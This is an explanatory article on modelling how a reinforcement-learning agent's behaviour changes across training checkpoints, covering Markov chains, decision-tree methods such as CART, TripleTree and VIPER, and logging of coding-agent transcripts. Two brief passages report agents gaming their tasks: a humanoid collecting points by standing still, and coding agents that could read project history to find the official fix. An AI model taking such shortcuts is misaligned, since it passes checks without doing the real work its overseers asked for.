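# Interpretable models of how an agent's behaviour changes across training checkpoints

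## What it means to model an agent's behaviour during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes a situation and acts, and its action affects what it observes next. It also receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to increase their total. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and in most current systems this is a neural network. Training changes the network gradually, so engineers save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, along the way. They usually track progress with a learning curve, which plots the reward that successive versions collect. Because the curve shows only how well each version performs, researchers fit small, readable models to the agent's behaviour to learn what each version does and how that changes.

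In a simple example, an agent moves through a three-by-three grid of cells with a pillar in the middle cell. It starts in the south-west corner and must reach the north-east corner. Each attempted move gives a reward of −1, and arrival gives a reward of 10. One attempt in ten fails and leaves the agent where it was. An episode is one run from start to arrival, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Checkpoint A usually goes up the west wall and then along the north wall. Checkpoint B, from later in the same training run, usually goes along the south wall and then up the east wall. Both routes take four successful moves, which require 4/0.9 ≈ 4.44 attempts on average, so each has an expected return of 10 − 4.44 = 5.56.

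A and B are two points at the same height on the learning curve. Suppose that A heads north out of the starting corner 80% of the time and east 20% of the time, that B does the reverse, and that both then follow the walls to the goal. Any other split would also give a return of 5.56, so you can't tell from the return how often each one goes north or east. But if someone later leaves a crate in the south-east corner, B will get stuck behind it in 80% of episodes and A in 20%.

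Real training runs show the same thing on a larger scale. *ALLSTEPS* (2020), a study of simulated characters learning to cross stepping stones, warns that a policy could collect up to 2,000 points by standing still on the first step, because the humanoid earned a bonus for staying upright. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) start from the premise that agents with deep networks often reach the same return but behave very differently. They measure something narrower, how much returns vary when a trained agent receives one more update from a different random batch of data. For a standard algorithm on a simulated two-legged walker, the standard deviation was about 799 points, so even the height of a point on the curve depends partly on chance.

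*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the preferred action changes in agents that learn Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10% of all states. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, each update still changed it in about 5%. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that each update trains the network on a small batch of states but also changes its outputs for states outside the batch. A policy can therefore keep changing even when the learning curve is flat. Much of the difference between two checkpoints may also be churn of no lasting importance, which makes the agent's behaviour harder to model.

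### A fixed room and a changing policy

To compare A and B we need a description of behaviour that leaves reward out. The state is the description of the agent's situation at one moment: in the room, the cell it occupies; for a robot, its positions and speeds. Two successive states form a transition. What the agent does and what the room does both shape a transition, and it helps to write the two separately. Let π_i(a|s) be the probability that the policy at checkpoint i chooses action a in state s, and let T(s′|s,a) be the probability that this action leads to state s′. The probability of moving from s to s′ at checkpoint i is then a sum over the available actions:

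P_i(s′|s) = Σ_a π_i(a|s) T(s′|s,a)

From the starting corner, checkpoint A moves north with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and east with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. It slips and stays put with the remaining probability of 0.10. For checkpoint B, the first two probabilities are swapped, so it moves north with probability 0.18 and east with probability 0.72. Calculating these probabilities for every cell gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

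T has no subscript i in the formula because the environment is the same for every policy. The floor is as slippery for B as for A and the pillar has not moved, so any difference between P_A and P_B must come from the policy. *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) builds its method on this view. Training produces a sequence of policies, and the fixed environment turns each policy into a Markov chain, so the history of learning becomes a sequence of Markov chains over the same states. The method needs data only on which policy was acting, the state before and the state after. It does not use the learning algorithm or the reward.

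A change in the chain P_i implies a change in the policy, but the policy can change without changing P_i. In the starting corner, for example, south and west both push the agent into a wall, so switching from one to the other would leave P_i the same. Schaul and colleagues found that most of the switches behind the churn in Atari games were not between equivalent actions like these, and that giving the agents extra, redundant actions made little difference to the rate of churn.

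The argument also requires T to stay fixed, but some training schemes make the task harder as the agent improves, and others train it alongside agents that are also learning. A change in the chain could then come from the agent or from T. *ALLSTEPS* used schemes of the first kind, and tested all its policies on steps drawn uniformly from the same range to make the comparison fair.

Most tasks have too many states to list. A robot's speed, for example, can take any value, so the modeller has to group states into regions, or abstract states, and count transitions between regions. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the grouped process may no longer be a Markov chain, and that its probabilities may depend on the policy in ways the original ones did not. Suppose the three cells of the room's west column form one region. An agent in the north-west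 cell is about to leave the region, while an agent in the cell below cannot leave on its next step, so the region alone is not enough to predict what happens next. The chance of leaving the column on any one step, averaged over an episode, is about 0.35 for A and 0.64 for B, but A and B choose differently in only one of the three cells. In the other two, the policy is identical and only the time spent there has changed. A difference between two region-level chains still comes from the policy, but it does not show exactly where in the region the policy changed.

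A decision tree can also model the policy directly. It sorts cases into end groups, called leaves, through a series of threshold tests. Suppose the columns of the room are numbered x = 1, 2, 3 from west to east and the rows y = 1, 2, 3 from south to north. A tree for A's preferred moves first tests whether x is below 1.5. If it is, the tree tests whether y is below 2.5, and gives north for yes and east for no. Otherwise, it tests whether x is below 2.5, and gives east for yes and north for no. The tree for B needs one further test in the west column, which gives east if y is below 1.5. The change is easy to see when the two trees are side by side. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, uses trees both to describe policies and to divide the state space for models of dynamics.

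### Three things that "state" can mean

So far, "state" has meant the agent's situation. The phrase "the agent's state" has two other common uses. Each use leads to a different model, so a reader who confuses them will misread the models.

Suppose that the agent must collect a key in the north-west corner before the goal will open, and that its sensors show only the cell it is in. The right move in a given cell then depends on whether the agent already has the key, which it cannot currently observe. It can act correctly only if its network carries numbers forward from one step to the next, as part of its hidden state. Only some networks have such a memory. Of the two Atari agents that Schaul and colleagues studied, one was recurrent, meaning that it carried information between steps, and the other was not. A Markov chain over cells would mix the agent's behaviour when it has the key with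 its behaviour when it doesn't, so the appropriate model here is a finite-state model of the memory itself, with a small number of memory states and rules for moving between them.

The remaining use concerns the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) computed 14 summary measurements of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that an unobserved sequence of discrete states produced the measurements. The model assigns one state to each whole checkpoint, so a training run follows a path through the states. On a task of adding numbers modulo 113, some of their 40 runs learned to generalise thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before others. The fastest of the three paths they singled out went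 straight from the initial state to the final one, with a drop of 1.68 standard deviations in the overall size of the weights. The slower paths began with a smaller or larger drop. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied the approach to language models, also with 14 measurements, and two standard criteria for choosing the number of states both selected five.

Hu and colleagues modelled classifiers and language models, which do not move through an environment, so it would be a mistake to treat the states they found as descriptions of an agent's behaviour. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) took two checkpoints of an agent trained by imitation, changed the weights in small steps along the directions in which training moves them, and measured the reward at each point. Good and bad policies had very similar weights. Their average weight sizes would be almost the same, so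 a model built on such averages could easily put them in one state. Checkpoints A and B might share a weight state too, so one has to record where the agent goes to learn which wall it follows.

### Two timescales

The sequence of Markov chains describes behaviour on two timescales. Within an episode, the policy is fixed, and a single chain P_i describes how likely each state is to follow another. Over training, the policy changes, and comparing P_i with P_j describes that change. Bewley and colleagues phrase the short-term question as "when you go here, what happens next?" and the long-term one as what the agent did in the past, and when, how and why that changed. In the room, A goes from the starting corner to the cell to the north with frequency 0.72, which answers the short-term question. The fall to 0.18 in B is a change on the long timescale.

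Bewley and colleagues could separate the two easily because their agents updated the policy once per episode. Their maze agent trained for 750 episodes of at most 200 steps, which gives 750 chains with one episode of data each. One episode is far too little data to estimate a chain, so they pool neighbouring episodes into time windows, assuming that the policy changes little from one episode to the next. Many algorithms update much more often. One of the Atari agents in the churn study updated every 16 frames, so a single game recorded during training comes from a long series of slightly different policies. Checkpoints remove this difficulty because one can run a saved copy for any number of episodes without further learning.

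### Why look for contrasts

A chain for each of a dozen checkpoints is a lot to read, so the modeller has to decide what to keep. Bewley and colleagues keep what best distinguishes the chains from one another. They justify this by citing the philosophers Germund Hesslow, Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton for the view that people explain things by looking for contrasts with alternative cases. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it came to India rather than to other countries. What counts as a good explanation of the same famine therefore depends on the comparison. Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that people ask for contrastive explanations and find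 complete ones too burdensome. One form of question it lists is why an object has one property at one time and a different one later, which is what one asks about A and B. It also cites Lipton's requirement that the two cases share a largely similar history, so that the differences stand out. Two checkpoints from one training run meet this requirement unusually well.

I doubt that the philosophy can carry all of this weight.

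Philosophers dispute how far this point extends. According to Miller's survey, Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every plain question contains an implicit comparison. Woodward (2026), in *What Explains Causal Selection*, argues that singling out one cause is only one of many kinds of causal judgement. A list of differences between two checkpoints also does not explain those differences, because it does not identify what in training caused them. Experiments are needed to test whether such lists help readers, and Bewley includes thorough user evaluations in real-world domains among the work still to be done.

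A more practical objection is that a model built to show differences omits what stayed the same. Bewley and colleagues applied their method to a simulated lunar lander, and 8 of the 11 boundaries it drew concerned the craft's sideways position or motion. They attribute this to gravity, which largely governs the vertical motion and so keeps it constant over learning. The omission suits somebody who wants to know how the agent changed. But an engineer deciding whether the final lander is safe needs to know how fast it comes down, and a habit that was equally dangerous in the first and last checkpoints would not lead the method to draw a boundary. The engineer needs a model of the final checkpoint alone, fitted to everything it does.

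## Recording behaviour at each checkpoint

Most of these models start from a table of transitions. Each row holds the checkpoint number and the states before and after a step. Adding the action, episode number and step number takes almost no extra work. The action is useful because a policy can change without changing the transitions.

### The training log or fresh runs

Training already generates transitions, so they can be logged without running the agent again. However, many agents update their policy in the middle of an episode. Suppose an update turns checkpoint A into checkpoint B just after the agent reaches the north-west cell. The log will attribute the rest of the walk along the north wall to B, even though B seldom goes to that cell.

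Bewley and colleagues avoided this by updating the networks only once per episode, which meant changing the training. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that usually updates its networks after every step. They instead waited until the last step of an episode and then processed one batch of data for each step in the episode, so the agent still learned from the same number of batches. Only someone who controls the training code can make this change, and it slightly alters the training they want to observe.

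A log also contains exploration noise. Agents in training act partly at random to discover better actions, and soft actor-critic includes a bonus for staying random. Engineers often switch this randomness off at deployment, so the logged behaviour is more erratic than the deployed agent's. That is fine for studying how the agent explored, but it makes it harder to tell what the agent had learned by a certain point.

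Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how misleading a training log can be. They trained agents on seven simulated control tasks with the PPO algorithm, using 30 random seeds per task. As a reference, they ran every policy from the same 500 starting states and averaged its returns. Estimates from recent training episodes were further from this reference than estimates from a handful of fresh episodes. The log estimates were also smoother, so drops in performance appeared late or looked smaller than they were. On the lunar lander and a simulated swimmer, including more of the log could make the estimate worse, because older episodes came from policies less like the current one. The study concerns returns, but transition counts from the same log would also combine data from different policies.

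The alternative is to load each saved checkpoint and run it with learning switched off. If every checkpoint starts from the same states, differences between checkpoints cannot be due to luck in the starting states. Echevarrieta and colleagues point out that Stable-Baselines3, a popular library, draws new starting states for each evaluation by default. Other sources of chance can be fixed too. In the room, one could decide in advance that the third and eleventh attempted moves fail for both A and B. In most tasks, matching chance events this way becomes less effective once two episodes diverge, because the same random number then affects a different situation.

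Fresh runs of saved checkpoints also allow equal sample sizes. In the maze log, an episode contributes up to 200 transitions, and Bewley and colleagues weight each policy by the number it contributed. A late policy that reaches the goal in 50 steps therefore counts for a quarter as much as an early one that uses all 200. If the checkpoints were saved, one can run the late policy for four times as many episodes. Log data can still be reweighted, but the late policy's probabilities will be estimated from less data.

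Fresh runs can take more steps than training did. The maze agent trained for at most 150,000 steps, while recording 20 checkpoints for 50 episodes of 200 steps each would take up to 200,000, although without the computation that learning requires. Echevarrieta and colleagues ran five episodes per evaluation and spaced the evaluations so that their total computation stayed near 20% of that used for learning. That was enough to pick out good policies, but five episodes are too few for a detailed table of transitions.

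If nobody saved checkpoints, the log is the only record of the agent's earlier behaviour, and it may be incomplete. Soft actor-critic learns from a store of past transitions called a replay buffer, which is easy to mistake for a log. In the maze experiment, the buffer held only 20,000 transitions, or the last 100 full-length episodes out of 750.

### How many checkpoints, and where

If the agent's preference for north in the starting corner fell from 80% to 20% and returned to 80% every 200 updates, checkpoints saved every 200 updates would all show the same preference.

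Real training runs also go back and forth, if less regularly. To measure this, Echevarrieta and colleagues define the degradation of a policy as

δ = (best − current) / (best − min(current, mean))

Here "best" is the highest return of any policy so far, "current" is the return of the latest policy, and "mean" is the average return of all policies so far. If the best policy scored 100, the average is 40 and the latest scored 70, then δ = 30/60 = 0.5. A δ of 0 means the latest policy is the best yet, and 1 means it has fallen to the average or below. The median δ ranged from 0.02 on the lunar lander to 0.44 on a two-legged walker, where a typical policy had lost 44% of the gap between the average and the best. Harder tasks tended to have higher values, but this pattern comes from only seven tasks and one algorithm.

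These swings matter to anyone who treats the last checkpoint as "the trained agent". When δ was between 0.25 and 0.75, the policy that did best in fresh evaluation episodes beat the last policy in 95% of comparisons, excluding ties. Someone comparing the first checkpoint with the last could therefore mistake a temporary dip for something the agent learned. Since behaviour can change while the return stays level, the swings in return may understate how much behaviour changes.

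Language models fluctuate in a similar way. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, trained a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. They tested a checkpoint every 100 training steps on 19 cases, and another language model judged whether each answer passed. They then tested at shorter intervals around the promising checkpoints, for example every ten steps. In the two runs that produced the released models, every checkpoint passed at least 14 cases, but scores rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next. The released checkpoints came from steps 690 and 590, so testing only multiples of 100 would have missed both. The grading model may have caused some of the fluctuation, and with 19 cases a single changed verdict moves the score by about five percentage points. The Copilot model also answers in one response rather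 than acting over many turns, so the result may not carry over directly to agents.

Gong and colleagues searched around high scores, which made sense because they wanted the best checkpoint. In a study of how behaviour changes, the same approach would record too many peaks and make learning look steadier than it was. Saving at a fixed interval avoids this. Saving a few checkpoints very close together at several points in the run also helps, because the differences among them show how much behaviour varies from one update to the next. A change between early and late checkpoints is interesting only if it is larger than this variation.

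Storage is hardly a constraint for small agents. A policy network like the one Bewley and colleagues used for the lander has about 70,000 weights and takes up roughly 0.3 MB, so saving a copy after each of its 250 training episodes would take about 70 MB. A language model with four billion weights takes up 8 GB at two bytes per weight, and 135 copies would fill more than a terabyte. In either case, it is better to save more checkpoints than one plans to run, because a missing checkpoint is hard to recreate later.

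The record should also include a stretch in which the agent does not change. In the lander experiment, the agent acted at random for 250 episodes before learning began, so any change a method found within that stretch would be noise. With saved checkpoints, one can record the same checkpoint twice with different random seeds and use the difference between the recordings as a baseline for a statistical test.

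### Features and endings

The fitted model can use only the features in the record. In the maze, the agent sets its own velocity at each step, so its two position coordinates describe the state completely. The lander's state requires eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the angle, one for how fast the angle is changing, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground. Without the vertical speed, a gentle descent would look the same as a fall at the same height.

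The features can differ from those the agent observes. In the version of the room with a key, the agent's sensors show only its cell, but whoever records the data can add a column for whether it has the key. A model could then separate the agent's behaviour with the key from its behaviour without it. Bewley and colleagues suggest adding actions and rewards to the state as well. But with each extra feature, the fitting procedure is more likely to find a boundary by chance.

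Each feature has to mean the same thing at every checkpoint. Many training programs rescale the agent's observations using running averages, which drift as the agent visits new places. A recorded position of 0.5 may therefore refer to different places early and late in training, and a model would show a change in behaviour where only the scale had changed. Echevarrieta and colleagues switched this rescaling off in all seven tasks to keep conditions uniform. If the agent needs rescaling, one can leave it on and record the raw values.

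The end of an episode needs separate treatment because the last state has no successor. If a program writes all the states in one list, the last state of each episode is followed by the first state of the next, and the agent appears to jump from the north-east corner of the room to the south-west. Bewley and colleagues add an artificial terminal state, which the agent never leaves, and record the end of every episode as a transition to it. The model can then show where and how often episodes end, which is important for a lander that may crash.

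They use a single terminal state, although an episode in the maze can end in the goal, in a penalty area or at the time limit. The agent's last region usually shows which of these happened. I would still give the time limit its own terminal state, because whoever set up the runs chose that limit. Otherwise an agent stuck behind the crate in the south-east corner would look as if it had finished there.

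### How far the data stretch

Dividing the state space into more regions gives a more detailed model, but spreads the same data over more kinds of transition. With m regions, an agent can go from each region to any of the m regions, including the one it is in, or to the terminal state, so there are m(m + 1) kinds of transition. The table gives the average number of observations of each kind from one episode of 200 steps and from 50 such episodes.

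| Regions | Possible transitions | Average count, 200 steps | Average count, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 500 |
| 8 | 72 | 2.8 | 139 |
| 12 | 156 | 1.3 | 64 |
| 25 | 650 | 0.3 | 15 |
| 50 | 2,550 | 0.08 | 4 |

The real counts are much less even than these averages. Most pairs of regions are not adjacent, and an agent often stays in one region for many steps, so a few transitions make up most of the data. Suppose an agent spends 1% of its time in a region and moves from there to a particular neighbour with probability 0.2. In 10,000 steps it makes about 100 steps from that region, which gives the estimate of 0.2 a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04. In 200 steps it makes about two, which is too few for a useful estimate. Steps from the same episode also tend to resemble one another, so the true error is larger than this formula gives.

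Estimating returns takes less data, since there is only one number to estimate per policy, but the amount still varies widely between tasks. Echevarrieta and colleagues checked how many episodes per policy were needed to closely reproduce the ranking they got from 500. Five were enough for a hopping robot, while the lunar lander needed 250. Testing the sample size on a few checkpoints first is therefore safer than borrowing a number from another task.

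### Agents whose state is text

A language-model agent reads a task, issues a command, reads the output and issues another command. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) train agents of this kind to fix software bugs. They describe the state as the contents of the files, the commands so far and the outputs of those commands. Two attempts will almost never share exactly the same state, so a table of raw transition counts would consist mostly of ones. It is more useful to label each turn as one of a few kinds of event and count how often each kind follows each kind.

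Suppose an agent lists a directory, opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, changes another line, runs the tests again and submits its work. The labels are read, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit. With a terminal state added, the transcript has seven transitions: two from edit to test, and one each from read to read, read to edit, test to edit, test to submit, and submit to the end. Summing these counts over many transcripts and dividing each one by the total for its starting event gives a Markov chain for the checkpoint. Song and colleagues found that most of the successful attempts they collected from two existing models took between 20 and 60 turns. A hundred transcripts of that length would give 2,000 to 6,000 transitions, plenty for five or six labels.

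The agent should attempt the same tasks at every checkpoint, with the same turn limit and the same sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Attempts that hit the turn limit need their own terminal state, because the agent did not choose to stop.

Choosing labels for an agent's actions matters as much as choosing features for a robot. Song and colleagues group commands into navigation, editing and execution, and their editing group includes the command for viewing a file. Under that grouping, an agent that opens ten files and changes none appears to make ten edits. They also disabled two commands that show a project's history, because agents could use them to find the official fix. If those commands were available and labelled "read", the label would not distinguish an agent that had learned to look up the answer from one that studied the code. Splitting "test"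 into passed and failed may also help, since what an agent should do next depends on the result.

Each event belongs to two transitions, so one labelling error affects both. If a labeller gets 10% of events wrong, independently, then 1 − 0.9² = 19% of transitions have at least one wrong end. The effect on a comparison depends on whether the error rate stays the same across checkpoints. Suppose an early checkpoint runs the tests after 80% of its edits and a late one after 40%. A labeller that misses a tenth of the tests at both checkpoints will report 72% and 36%, which shrinks the difference but doesn't change its direction.

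Two checkpoints might both test after 80% of their edits, but the late one might run half of its tests through a script of its own. If the labeller doesn't recognise those runs as tests, the measured rates will be 80% and 40%, as if the agent had halved its testing. This is a serious risk because training often changes how a model phrases its commands. To check for it, someone should label a sample of turns from each checkpoint by hand, without knowing which checkpoint they came from, and compare the labeller's error rates between checkpoints.

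Published training curves for these agents usually summarise whole attempts. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained language models to work at a command line and tracked reward, attempt length and entropy (a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words) during reinforcement learning. Before this stage, some models had learned only to imitate an expert's commands, while others had also learned to predict the computer's responses. For the models with four billion weights, the two runs began with similar reward and entropy. By the end, the model that had also learned to predict responses had higher reward, higher entropy and shorter attempts.

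The two runs with eight billion weights converged to the same training reward but differed in entropy. On a separate set of 89 tasks, the model trained only on commands solved 12.3% with a single attempt, and the other model solved 11.0%. With 16 attempts per task, the model trained only on commands solved fewer tasks than the other, 23.6% against 27.0%. This reversal is suggestive at best, because each gap is a little under two standard errors and the standard errors do not include variation between training runs.

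Zhang and colleagues measured entropy in two ways, once on attempts that each final model had produced itself and once on the same 200 transcripts for every model. Entropy on the models' own attempts could differ because the models get into different situations, and using shared transcripts rules out that explanation. Both measurements put the two models in the same order.

Curves like these can still fail to show a change in behaviour. Checkpoints A and B in the room have the same return and average episode length. They also have the same entropy, because an 80/20 split is as uncertain as a 20/80 split. Event counts could distinguish such checkpoints, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Song and colleagues aimed to fit a contrastive model to their transcripts. Bewley and colleagues say their approach could in principle handle discrete states, but they tested it only on continuous ones,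 so their results are not direct evidence that it would work on labelled events.

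## Fitting a decision tree to one checkpoint

The standard procedure for growing a decision tree from a table of a checkpoint's states and actions is CART (classification and regression trees), which dates from 1984. It starts with all the rows in one group and splits them at the threshold on a single feature that best separates rows with different actions. It then splits each new group in the same way until the tree reaches a limit on its depth or size.

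To find the best threshold, CART needs a measure of how mixed a group is. For a short list of possible actions it uses the Gini impurity,

I = 1 − Σ_a p_a²

where p_a is the share of the group's rows with action a. The impurity is 0 if every row has the same action and 0.5 for an even mix of two actions. The quality of a split is the amount by which it lowers the impurity, with each new group weighted by its number of rows:

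Q = I − (n₀I₀ + n₁I₁)/n

Take ten episodes of checkpoint A, eight along the north route and two along the south route. Leaving out failed attempts, they contain 40 moves, 20 north and 20 east, so I = 0.5. Splitting at y = 2.5 separates the top row, where all 16 moves go east, from the two lower rows, where 20 moves go north and 4 go east. The top row has an impurity of 0 and the rest has 1 − (20/24)² − (4/24)² = 0.278. The quality of the split is therefore

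Q = 0.5 − (16 × 0 + 24 × 0.278)/40 = 0.333

None of the other possible thresholds (x = 1.5, x = 2.5 and y = 1.5) gives more than 0.06, so CART chooses y = 2.5. It next splits the lower rows at y = 1.5 and then separates the three cells of the south row. The finished tree has five leaves, one each for the top row, the middle row and the three southern cells.

The four-leaf tree given for A in the first section is smaller than CART's and predicts the same preferred move in every cell. CART doesn't find it because it takes the best split available at each step and never revisits earlier splits. The four-leaf tree starts by splitting at x = 1.5, which ties for the worst first split.

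### TripleTree

A tree grown this way describes only which action the agent chooses. One of its leaves covers the middle row, which has one cell west of the pillar and one east of it. A goes north from both, but the western cell is three moves from the goal and the eastern cell is one move away.

Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, grow trees whose leaves group states that are alike in action, in value and in how the state changes. They need the state, action and reward at every step, in order. From these they calculate two more quantities for each step t:

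V_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

D_t = S_{t+1} − S_t

V_t is the value, which is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode, with later rewards weighted less by the discount factor γ. D_t is the change in each feature of the state over one step.

The impurity measure for actions is the Gini impurity, or the variance if the actions are continuous, and for value it is the variance. (The Gini formula printed in the paper has a 1 where the number of rows should be.) For the change of state, Bewley and Lawry divide the variance of each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation over the whole dataset, then add up the results. The division is meant to stop features with large numbers from dominating. As printed, the formula only partly achieves this, because a variance divided by a standard deviation still depends on the units. Switching a position from metres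 to centimetres, for example, would multiply its contribution by 100. Dividing by the overall variance instead would remove the problem.

The three impurities are on different scales, so Bewley and Lawry divide each improvement by the impurity of the whole dataset before combining them:

Q* = θ_A Q_A/I_A + θ_V Q_V/I_V + θ_D Q_D/I_D

The weights θ = [θ_A, θ_V, θ_D] set how much each quantity counts towards a split's score, and [1, 0, 0] gives an ordinary policy tree. In the room, splitting at y = 2.5 removes 0.333/0.5 = 67% of the action impurity. If we take the expected return from each cell as its value, the same split removes 53% of the variance in value. With weights of [0.5, 0.5, 0], the split would score 0.60.

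TripleTree also differs from CART in the order of its splits. CART finishes one branch before starting the next, so a limit on the number of leaves could leave some branches detailed and others crude. TripleTree always splits the leaf whose weighted impurity multiplied by its number of rows is largest. This adds detail where the agent spends much of its time and its behaviour varies most.

Once the tree has reached its final size, the order of the data can be used to model how the agent moves between leaves. Bewley and Lawry treat each unbroken stay in a leaf as one visit. For leaves L and L′, they calculate the share of visits to L that end with a move to L′, and the average length of those visits in steps. In the action tree for A, 80% of visits to the starting corner end with a move to the middle row and 20% with a move to the next cell along the south wall. With failed attempts included,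 as before, a visit to the corner lasts 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 steps on average.

As with the west column earlier, the region alone is not enough to predict what happens next. Of the ten visits to the middle row, eight are to the western cell and lead to the top row, and two are to the eastern cell and lead to the goal. The model multiplies the transition probabilities, so it gives a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance to an episode that goes from the starting corner to the middle row and then straight to the goal, even though no such route exists. Giving value some weight would help, because the two cells have different values and a further split would separate them.

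### A road and a lunar lander

Bewley and Lawry first tested the method on a simulated road with a wall at each end. The state has two variables, position from 0 to 3 and speed from −0.1 to 0.1, and the agent can only accelerate slightly to the left or right. Hitting a wall ends the episode with a reward or a penalty. Until then, the agent earns or loses reward in proportion to its speed. They calculated the best policy for four versions of these rewards, recorded 10,000 samples from each policy and grew trees of up to 200 leaves.

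Trees grown for a single quantity predicted that quantity best. With enough leaves, trees that weighted the quantities equally predicted actions and changes of state almost as well as the specialised trees, although they lagged at around 50 to 100 leaves. They were noticeably worse at predicting value, which varied widely in some regions where the agent's action did not.

In an appendix to their 2020 preprint, Bewley and Lawry compared 21 sets of weights. For each set, they divided the three prediction errors each by the corresponding error of a one-leaf tree, and looked for weights that kept the largest of the three ratios low. They chose θ = [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] by eye from plots. The choice depends on the task, since it gives extra weight to whatever is hard to predict in that task.

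The second test was the lunar lander, using the highest-scoring trained agent from a public collection. Bewley and Lawry recorded 100,000 observations and used equal weights to grow a tree of up to 1,000 leaves. They chose the 450-leaf version based on error on separate validation data. That tree's errors were well above zero, especially for changes of state.

The agent flew asymmetrically even though the task is symmetric. It obtained more value and took a straighter path when it came in from the left. From the right, it swung wider and sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground into position. It returned directly to upright when tilted one way but tended to overshoot when tilted the other.

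These patterns would be hard to find by reading 450 leaves one at a time, so Bewley and Lawry plotted the leaves on two features at once, such as horizontal and vertical position, and averaged over leaves that overlapped. These plots show the differences in value and in the curve of the path. The evidence for the missed landings and the overshooting comes from paths they simulated by linking leaves together, which can include routes the agent never takes, as in the middle row of the room. Starting the real agent on each side of the landing zone would be an easy way to check those two findings.

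### Policy trees and what they guarantee

Most work on decision trees for agents models the policy alone. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced a widely cited method, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It first records the policy network's actions and fits a tree to them. An imperfect tree soon reaches states that the network would have avoided, so VIPER then runs the tree, looks up what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. It repeats this process many times and keeps the tree that performs best.

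VIPER also samples states more often when a mistake there could lose more reward. The sampling probability is proportional to V(s) − min_a Q(s,a), the gap between the expected future reward under the network's policy and that after the worst possible action. This keeps trees small. For a perfect score on the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), while an older method without this weighting needed 7,967.

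VIPER's weighting is less suitable for comparing checkpoints. In the starting corner of the room, the worst action is to push against a wall, which wastes one move, while in every other cell the worst action takes the agent backwards, which wastes two. VIPER would therefore give the starting corner half the weight of any other cell, although it is the only cell where A and B prefer different moves.

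Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward a copied policy can lose, but the proof requires a kind of loss function that decision trees do not have. VIPER's trees are therefore not guaranteed to match the network. Their advantage is that a program can check them. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test runs. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could lose. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree and proved that it could no longer lose from any permitted starting position. The original network did not fail from the position the solver found. A tree can therefore match a network's score and still have a fault that the network lacks, so a fault in the tree is only a reason to test the network.

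Size is also a problem. The tree extracted for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through a deep VIPER tree themselves, even though the rules behind any single action can always be listed. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), by Vos and Verwer, argues that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

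A different approach is to search through all possible small trees. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) does this for deterministic environments that can be run but whose inner workings are unknown. The user supplies the permitted thresholds, a size limit and the starting states. The program then returns the smallest of the trees that reach the goal in the fewest steps, or establishes that no permitted tree can reach it.

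The running time grows exponentially with the size of the tree. With 40 permitted thresholds and two actions, there are 40³ × 2⁴ = 1,024,000 ways to fill in a tree of a given shape with three tests. Demirović and colleagues avoid trying most of them by skipping thresholds that cannot change the agent's path. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the lowest value that passed the test was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would change nothing, so the program skips to 3. On a task in which a car must climb a hill, this cut the number of trees tried from 518,000 to about 20,000. Even so, raising the number of thresholds per feature from 5 to 20 increased the running time for larger trees from about 6 seconds to 446 seconds.

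This guarantee concerns the task, not any particular network. If moves in the room never failed, Demirović and colleagues' program would return the same shortest-route tree whether we were studying checkpoint A or B. An engineer can use the program to check whether a small tree could replace the agent, but a description of a checkpoint has to come from that checkpoint's own behaviour.

### Comparing two trees

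Trees fitted separately to two checkpoints are hard to compare because they can divide the space into different regions. Suppose the first tree splits a position at 0.48 and the second splits it at 0.53. If the position is between those values 10% of the time at both checkpoints, the share of time in the left-hand leaf will differ by ten percentage points even if the checkpoints behave identically. Cutting the space along the boundaries of both trees would give regions that fit either one, but two trees of 450 leaves each could produce as many as 202,500 regions.

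The trees can also differ in structure. CART's first split for A was at y = 2.5, but ten episodes of B, two along the north route and eight along the south route, give a first split at x = 2.5. Each tree has five leaves, and they share only the starting corner. The agent's preferred move changed in only one cell, but someone comparing the trees might conclude that it had relearned the whole task. The rest of the difference comes from how often A and B visit each cell, which determines how many rows that cell contributes.

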